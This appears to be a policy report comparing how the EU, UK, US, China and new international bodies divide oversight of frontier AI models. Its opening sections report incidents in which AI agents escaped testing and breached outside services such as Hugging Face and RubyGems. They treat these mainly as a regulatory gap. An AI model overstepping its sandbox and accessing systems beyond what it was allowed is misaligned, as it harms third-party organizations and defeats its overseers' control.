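Until August 2, 2026, the AI Office depended heavily on developers' cooperation. The Next Web reported that the EU spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June. The Office can now demand information, evaluate models and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, pointed out that a developer risks a fine just for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation.

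According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the procedural rules that took effect on August 10 cover how developers must give technical access to a model, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how a developer can answer preliminary findings. The Office is small for this work. In June, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety.

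The first serious test came from the summer's security incidents, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

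In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, so it has not found that either company broke the law.

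The EU AI Office may not have the power to pursue these cases. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development, and both incidents happened during tests. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews report. He thought it was a stretch to say a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped from a test.

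An anonymous Commission official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the law applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU.

A month earlier, the Commission had described its powers more broadly. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that developers' duties to control serious risks last "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. This is hard to reconcile with the anonymous official's position, which would wait for harm outside the laboratory, because a developer could break duties that begin with training even if nothing escaped. People who spoke to Bloomberg said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to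 assess risks during internal research, which is closer to the broader view.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, attributes the difficulty to the EU's decision to write the AI Act as product legislation, which is built around the moment when a company places something on the market. That works for a product like a toaster, which can't do much damage before anyone buys it, but an AI agent with internet access can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

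One of the Act's duties may already apply to tests. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI's failure to file a report required by the Act on a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, its strongest remedy, ordering a company to withdraw a model, may not be very useful. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin noted that the company can say it has already shut that model down and moved to another. He suggested instead checking whether developers keep their promises in the EU's code of practice, and possibly restricting their models' internet access until they fix the safety problems.

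The dispute is about when supervision begins, so it would have arisen no matter how the EU had divided models from uses. A treaty that gave a frontier agency authority over "released" models could easily repeat the mistake.

### Britain's regulators and its testing institute

The United Kingdom initially agreed with the critics and decided against a single AI regulator. In a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government said it expected one to cause confusion and conflict with the work of existing expert regulators. It instead set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, which had no legal force of their own. Existing regulators would apply them in their own fields. Diagnostic software would stay with the medicines regulator, for example, and hiring software with the data protection and equality regulators.

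Eight months later, in November 2023, the same government announced a separate body for frontier models, the AI Safety Institute, around the time of its international summit at Bletchley Park. A later government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and researches ways to make AI safer. Developers give it access by agreement, and because it is not a regulator, it can't order them to change a model or delay a release.

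The UK government explained in February 2024 why sector regulators might not be enough. Most existing law applied to the organizations that used AI, but those organizations might be badly placed to find or reduce risks in a highly capable general-purpose system. A hospital can check whether a model reads scans accurately, but it has no realistic way to find out whether the same model would help someone make a pathogen. The government thought binding rules for developers would eventually be necessary but did not want to introduce them yet.

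The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Ministers who had argued for relying on existing regulators soon decided they also needed a specialist body, which is good evidence that those regulators leave a gap in the oversight of model developers. The British experience is much weaker evidence that a testing body without legal powers can fill that gap.

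### The United States

The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it and gave it a stronger focus on national security. CAISI has voluntary agreements with developers to test their models for abilities such as hacking. Existing agencies handle most uses of AI. For example, the Food and Drug Administration reviews diagnostic software, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces discrimination law when employers use AI.

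The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress, says that Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It prefers industry-led standards and existing regulators with expertise in their subjects. But it also asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for any dangers.

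It also distinguishes upstream development from downstream use in its recommendations on the states. States could still enforce general laws on fraud and child protection against AI companies, and could decide how their own police and schools use AI. They would not regulate AI development, which the White House regards as inherently interstate and important to foreign policy and national security. Defenders of an international agency make a similar argument about countries.

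Some states have acted anyway. New York's RAISE Act created an Office of AI Transparency for large frontier developers inside the state's Department of Financial Services, as PJ Media (2026) notes in an opinion piece on the White House plan. The department mainly supervises banks and insurers, so New York's choice shows that a new mandate doesn't always need a new agency.

In 2026 Trump also issued an executive order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published in June, calls the order an important step but asks Congress for something more durable. Executive orders can be short-lived. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after it was issued.

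OpenAI's blueprint would have Congress make CAISI permanent and give it a formal role. Once the center had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to undergo its tests before public release. It would examine a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would have to publish the center's findings and its own response.

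Under the plan, CAISI would also set standards for outside assessors and certify them. These assessors would periodically examine leading developers, including how they use powerful models internally. CAISI would also develop ways to measure how much AI is speeding up AI development. OpenAI wants the center to have access to classified computers and to government experts on cyberattacks and weapons, a level of access no private tester could match.

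The blueprint would have one body evaluate frontier models and leave most other AI questions to other agencies and the states. Those agencies would strengthen defenses in fields such as public health and cybersecurity. The states would keep responsibility for subjects such as education and the protection of young people, but federal law would override their rules on frontier safety.

Some of the details favor developers. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, a company could release its model without penalty, so an underfunded center would let models through untested. OpenAI would be among the first companies to benefit. Its 2023 proposal for an international authority went further than the blueprint, since that body could have restricted how companies deployed their systems. But the blueprint still asks for more than OpenAI did seven months earlier, when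 it argued in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that almost all uses of current AI should face minimal additional regulation.

The blueprint also has a gap similar to the EU's. Companies would have to report critical safety incidents involving "deployed models", which might not cover an agent that escaped during training or testing. The periodic assessments could reveal such an escape later, but the organization whose systems the agent had entered would need to know much sooner.

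Existing regulators are acting without waiting for Congress. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that the administration regularly prevents model releases on unspecified grounds, so the administration may also be exercising more control than its published policy suggests. In practice, responsibility for frontier models in the United States is spread among CAISI, the White House, security agencies, the FTC and several states.

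### China

China gives the leading role to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which existed long before general-purpose models and regulates the internet, including online content. In 2023 the CAC and six other government bodies, among them the ministries responsible for education, science, industry and public security, issued rules for generative AI services. Each of the seven is to oversee AI within its own responsibilities. The medical products regulator, which was not among them, approves diagnostic software.

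A company whose public AI service could influence opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and register with the CAC. The CAC reported that 302 generative AI services had registered by the end of 2024. The CAC therefore has a mandatory step before a service reaches the public, which Britain's institute and CAISI lack.

The CAC is responsible for online content, which probably explains both why it leads and what the tests emphasize. A 2024 technical document lists 31 risks for companies to check, mainly prohibited political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. A chatbot can pass by refusing to discuss forbidden subjects, so a pass is little evidence of whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid.

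The rules apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. If an AI system escaped during internal testing, the incident would largely fall outside the rules, though China's cybersecurity and criminal laws could still apply. The government planned a general AI law in 2023 and 2024 but had not passed one by the end of 2025.

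China also has research institutes that study catastrophic risk. One of them, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, helped lead the World Internet Conference report on frontier AI, which recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment when the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. The institute can influence the CAC and the ministries but lacks their powers.

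The CAC also works on questions that labor regulators handle elsewhere. Under its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, issued with three other bodies, platforms that use algorithms to assign work must protect workers' pay and rest. The CAC can do this because it shares the job with ministries that answer to the same leadership.

### How far the four agree

The table compares the four arrangements.

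| Government | Main body for models | Power over developers | Oversight of most uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Office | Demand information, test models, impose fines and restrict sales | National and sector authorities |
| UK | AI Security Institute | None; tests by agreement | Existing regulators |
| US | CAISI | None of its own; tests by agreement | Existing federal agencies and the states |
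| China | CAC | Require assessment and registration of public services | CAC and the ministries |

The EU, the UK, the US and China agree most about how to regulate uses of AI. All four have left AI used in diagnosis mainly to health authorities, and none has created a single regulator for every use. This supports the view that a broad agency would duplicate existing work. It doesn't show that every overlap is harmful, since the EU has deliberately made its supervisor of AI models responsible for some products built on those models.

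There is less agreement about models. The EU, the UK and the US each have a specialist body that tests frontier models. The British and American bodies concentrate on severe risks, as a narrow agency would, but have no legal powers over developers. The EU's AI Office has such powers, but its mandate is wider. China regulates models mainly when they are offered to the public as services. None of the four has yet given binding powers to a body whose mandate is limited to catastrophic risk.

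The similarities are also weaker evidence than they would be if the four had decided independently. Britain and the United States announced their institutes in the same week in 2023, and governments have copied ideas from one another since then. Politics and competition influenced the choices too. American dominance in AI is an explicit aim of the White House framework, and the EU described its 2026 amendment as a simplification for business.

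Setting up a body is also easier than equipping it. Most of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment had relatively well-prepared institutions and organization, but were weaker at technical evaluation and at checking whether companies comply. The assessment relied on public information, so it may have missed classified testing. By December 2026, the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge whether the European division of work prevents harm.

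### Why the lesson carries over only in part

Testing a model and judging a medical product take different skills, whether the system is national or international. But national governments can correct the division of work when it fails. Ministers or legislators can step in when two regulators both claim a case or both refuse it, and in China the party leadership can settle a dispute between the CAC and a ministry.

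No one has that authority over WHO, the WTO and a future AI agency. Their members could negotiate an agreement, but each organization has its own treaty, budget and membership, and a state that belonged to only one of them would not have to accept the result. Unclear boundaries could therefore be a more serious problem between international bodies than inside a government, and could last for decades.

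The EU comes closest to an international example, because 27 countries have agreed to let one office supervise models for all of them, but it has institutions that the wider world lacks. The Commission proposed the change to the AI Office's remit in November 2025, and it was law by July 2026. Member states approved it by majority vote, so no single government could block it. National authorities must cooperate with the AI Office, and the EU's Court of Justice can overturn the Office's decisions.

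European governments also gave up relatively little. Most frontier AI companies are American or Chinese, so the AI Office mainly supervises foreign developers, and it has influence over them because they want to sell in Europe. An international agency would need the United States and China to accept outside supervision of their own companies.

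## What scope new international AI bodies have been given

The United States and China have both taken part in new international bodies on AI since 2023, but neither has agreed to outside supervision of its AI companies. Some of the new bodies cover nearly all civilian AI, while others focus on testing advanced models. Comparing them is a rough test of the claim that a body with a wide scope will have weak powers.

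### The UN's decision in 2024

In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts, what international institutions AI needed. Its final report, in September 2024, recommended measures including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office within the UN Secretariat, but it did not recommend an agency. The experts had found that 118 countries, a majority, belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, that existing efforts were poorly coordinated, and that principles often led to little action. They thought a light set of institutions, working with existing bodies, could begin to fix these problems.

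The experts left open the possibility of a future agency, writing that states might need an institution to monitor, verify and enforce rules if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Danger from a few developers is easier to assign to one body than danger spread across every use of AI, so this left more room for a narrow agency than for a broad one. But the decision against an agency for now also rested on timing, so it only partly supports the view that AI is too cross-cutting for one.

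### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created two of the recommended bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. It covers the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, about as wide a subject as a civilian body could have. It summarizes existing research in a yearly report meant to inform policymakers without telling them what to do. It has little power and can't make a company hand over data or a model.

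The panel's subject is wide, but it has been able to concentrate on particular problems. In July 2026 it warned in a preliminary report that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). It published its brief on AI agents in September, soon after the Hugging Face breach. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026) describes another brief, released in November, on helping countries build AI capacity. The panel found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, and it encouraged countries to test AI in their own languages. A panel restricted to catastrophic risk probably could not have written the brief on capacity, though it could have written the one on agents.

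The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for all UN members, and companies, researchers and civil society groups also take part. At its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, participants spent two days discussing subjects including AI's risks, unequal access and human oversight. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The Dialogue has therefore filled much of the gap in participation that the Advisory Body identified, but it can't make rules.

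*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the UN as a leading force in responding to AI. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, thinks the UN has done little of substance on regulation, and points out that neither the panel nor the Dialogue can lead to binding law. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the UN has brought more countries into the discussion than anyone else but has gained no power over developers.

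The panel met resistance even though it can only publish reports. When the General Assembly approved its 40 members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favor, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. A US diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Modest powers may keep an AI body out of conflict with WHO or the ILO, but this one still drew opposition from a government that objects to any UN role in governing AI.

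### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only new body founded on its own treaty. Twenty-nine countries signed it in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records at least eight more signing at the end of that month, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. By November, China counted 38 founding members, Xinhua reported. The original signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, but the United States did not sign.

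The treaty gives WAICO a wide range of civilian subjects. The functions Magliveras lists include matching members that need AI with members that can supply it, helping countries build capacity, coordinating national strategies and technical standards, and encouraging open-source AI. WAICO is also meant to address AI's risks. None of the listed functions would let it inspect a developer, test a model before release or penalize a member.

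Some of these tasks could conflict, since encouraging open-source AI makes dangerous models harder to contain. The IAEA has a similar double role, but it has inspectors to guard against misuse. WAICO's functions do much more to spread AI than to control it.

Magliveras suggests that WAICO might eventually produce binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty. That seems doubtful, because the existing treaty refers to aligning and coordinating rules, not imposing them.

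WAICO could at least make decisions more easily than the parties to the conventional weapons treaty, any of whom can block a new protocol. Its Council is to seek consensus, but if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, provided two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, a meeting would need at least 26, and 18 votes could be enough for a decision. A member that disagreed could leave with a year's notice.

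WAICO has hardly begun. Its treaty takes effect after three ratifications, and China's was the first, approved by the National People's Congress Standing Committee on November 6. Magliveras warns that WAICO could start work with only three members if the other signatories are slow to ratify. It can accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort its purposes. Company funding would be more awkward for a body that had to judge those companies' models than for one that mainly offers training.

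China says it wants WAICO to focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries. This focus meets several of the Group of 77's demands but does little about catastrophic risk. A broad mandate with few powers also suits China, because WAICO inspections of frontier models would affect Chinese developers more than any other founding member's.

### The network of testing institutes

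The international network of AI safety institutes has a much narrower scope. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 so that their specialists could compare ways of testing advanced AI. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and emphasized measurement, evaluation and science instead.

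Its members have run several joint tests. In the first, British, American and Singaporean specialists tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. Members later tested AI agents for problems such as leaking sensitive information, helping with fraud and failing at cybersecurity. This work is useful to any future agency because governments can't apply a common standard if their testers get different results for the same model.

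The network has no more legal power over developers than the UN panel does. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model under EU law, but the other members can't use that power. The network therefore still depends on cooperation, even though it has the narrowest subject of these bodies and a small membership made up mostly of US allies.

### How the summits widened

The AI summits also began with a narrow subject. In November 2023, the British government gathered ministers and companies at Bletchley Park to discuss the safety of frontier AI. According to Digital Watch, 28 countries, including the United States and China, supported the resulting declaration. In Seoul in May 2024, governments added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, and leading companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks.

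The French government broadened the agenda further when it hosted the next meeting, the AI Action Summit, in February 2025, adding tracks on the future of work and on innovation and culture. About 60 countries, including China, signed the final statement, but Britain and the United States did not. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his Paris speech. Britain's complaint supports the view that a wide agenda weakens the result, but Vance's objection to regulation would apply equally to a narrow agenda.

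India then hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, which put more emphasis on development and access. More than 80 countries and organizations, including the United States and China, endorsed its voluntary declaration. By then the summits had become broader and won wider support, but participants made fewer promises that anyone could check.

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, had warned about this shortly before the Paris summit. They considered three possible scopes:

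- The governance and safety of advanced AI alone, which would allow concentrated work but might seem too negative.
- Advanced AI and its opportunities, such as faster scientific discovery, which could attract more countries.
- Advanced AI and unrelated topics, such as general cybersecurity or misinformation, which could entangle the summits in arguments over matters like social media.

They recommended two tracks. The core track would cover the governance of advanced AI, which they defined as general-purpose or specialized systems that match or exceed the most capable ones available. Countries would qualify through factors such as their AI abilities, expert talent or authority over leading developers, and those developers would also take part. The other track would cover AI's benefits and its wider effects on society. It would include more countries, and the host would set the agenda.

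This would keep the wider agenda from crowding out safety. But the countries in the core track would also choose the hosts, so countries without advanced AI would have less say over the whole summit series. The Congolese foreign minister's complaint that developing countries merely receive standards written by others would apply directly to this plan. Velasco and colleagues wanted annual summits, meetings in between and a small semi-permanent staff. They explicitly hoped to avoid a full bureaucracy, and their plan would not create a regulator.

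Several of the paper's 30 authors had already supported a narrow approach elsewhere. They include Trager and Belfield, who have each proposed an agency for frontier AI, so the paper is not independent support for keeping frontier AI separate.

### Renewed calls for oversight

Demands for something stronger grew in the second half of 2026. On September 16, Ivonne A-Baki, one of eight candidates for UN Secretary-General, called for the world to regulate AI as it does nuclear weapons, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). The incumbent, António Guterres, warned the same day that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026).

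A-Baki wanted the United States and China to reach an agreement, and she worried about the use of AI in a third world war. Her comparison implies a fairly narrow mandate with strong powers, but she did not propose an agency. The closest nuclear precedents for what she wanted are the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, rather than the IAEA. A narrow AI agency that excluded military AI, as most proposals do, would not address her main concern.

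Guterres made a more detailed request on November 23, at the Special Summit on AI Safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. He asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not do this work alone.

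Most of this is upstream work, so the framework implies a scope not much wider than a narrow agency's. The summit also left out military AI. It is less clear how much power Guterres had in mind. His envoy for digital technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). Without a treaty, an overseer would still have to ask developers for access.

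The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Those industries all have binding rules and regulators who can stop a product or close a plant. A voluntary framework could lead to such rules, but it would not hold AI companies to the same standard. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and states had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke.

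The summit's own statement, the Bridgetown Call to Action, is broader and urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Xinhua reported that participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. A body responsible for all this would need to raise money and run development projects as well as evaluate models.

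Capacity and safety overlap. Gill said high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A warning from an international agency that a model could attack hospital networks would be of little use to a government with nobody to act on it. This is a good reason to fund incident response alongside frontier testing, but a weaker reason to make the same agency responsible for data centers.

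Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted powers for individual governments. When asked, she agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" for a foreign developer's models in an emergency, and said the right to cut off access should be a condition of sale. That would not require an international agency, although a country as small as Barbados might need other buyers to insist on the same terms.

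Two other appeals focused on the most capable models or on AI security. Before the summit, 32 countries and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland to control frontier models. President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his own Paris Call for AI Security, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to get access to markets. This condition would put much more pressure on companies than a declaration would, and it resembles the use of airport access to enforce ICAO standards. So far, neither appeal has produced a body that could decide who complies.

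### Scope and power compared

The table includes only what each body can do under its own mandate. National regulators may have further powers.

| Body | Subjects | Who takes part | Powers | Main results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Nearly all civilian AI | 40 independent experts | Assess and publish evidence | A preliminary report, and briefs on agents and capacity |
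| Global Dialogue | AI governance in general | All UN members, with companies and civil society | Discuss | One session, with many countries new to the subject |
| WAICO | Civilian AI, especially access and cooperation | 38 founding members | Coordinate policies and support projects | A signed treaty, ratified by China |
| Institute network | Testing of advanced AI | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Compare methods and test jointly | Joint tests of models and agents |
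| AI summits | Frontier safety at first, then much of AI | Governments and companies that the host invites | Seek voluntary promises | Declarations and company safety frameworks |

The UN bodies and WAICO have broad scopes and weak powers, but the narrower bodies are weak too. None of the five can order a developer to submit a model for testing or to delay its release. Even the institute network lacks these powers, which suggests that a narrow subject and a small, friendly membership are not enough to produce them.

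The scope of the AI summits may have affected how specific their results were. The early summits led companies to publish safety frameworks, and Velasco and colleagues credit those summits with prompting national testing institutes and an international scientific report. The broader meetings in Paris and New Delhi produced mostly general statements. This is only modest evidence for keeping an agenda narrow, because the first summits could also pick the easiest steps and their hosts had unusual expertise in AI safety.

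Great-power politics explains the membership of these bodies better than their scope does. The institute network includes the United States but not China, while WAICO includes China but not the United States. Both countries attended the summits, where they could endorse a text without accepting inspections. An agency for frontier AI would need both countries as members.

Rivalry between the two is also only a partial explanation, because governments seem reluctant to let an outside body restrict their own companies even when they get along. Both supported the Bletchley declaration, but it was still voluntary. The Biden administration helped start the institute network with close allies and did not give it binding powers. Russia and the United States have both resisted binding rules even in the talks on autonomous weapons, where the subject is narrow.

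The clearest exception is the EU's AI Office, which has a wider remit than a narrow agency and far stronger powers than any of the five bodies in the table. A fairly broad body can therefore have strong powers when its members already trust common institutions and have little to lose from its decisions.

These comparisons can't cleanly separate the causes, because there are only five bodies and their scope and politics sometimes changed together. The Paris summit, for example, had a wider agenda than the earlier ones, but it also took place three weeks after Trump returned to office. Age may matter too. The IAEA was established three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, while the summit series, the oldest of these efforts, began only about three years ago.

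On this evidence, states' unwillingness to accept outside control explains the bodies' lack of power better than their breadth does. A stricter test would be to offer the United States and China binding rules for frontier models alone, which none of the five bodies has done. Guterres's framework could come closer to such a test if states negotiated independent evaluation separately from funding for computing power. Many developing countries would probably resist this, because they would lose their best chance to ask for access in return for their support.
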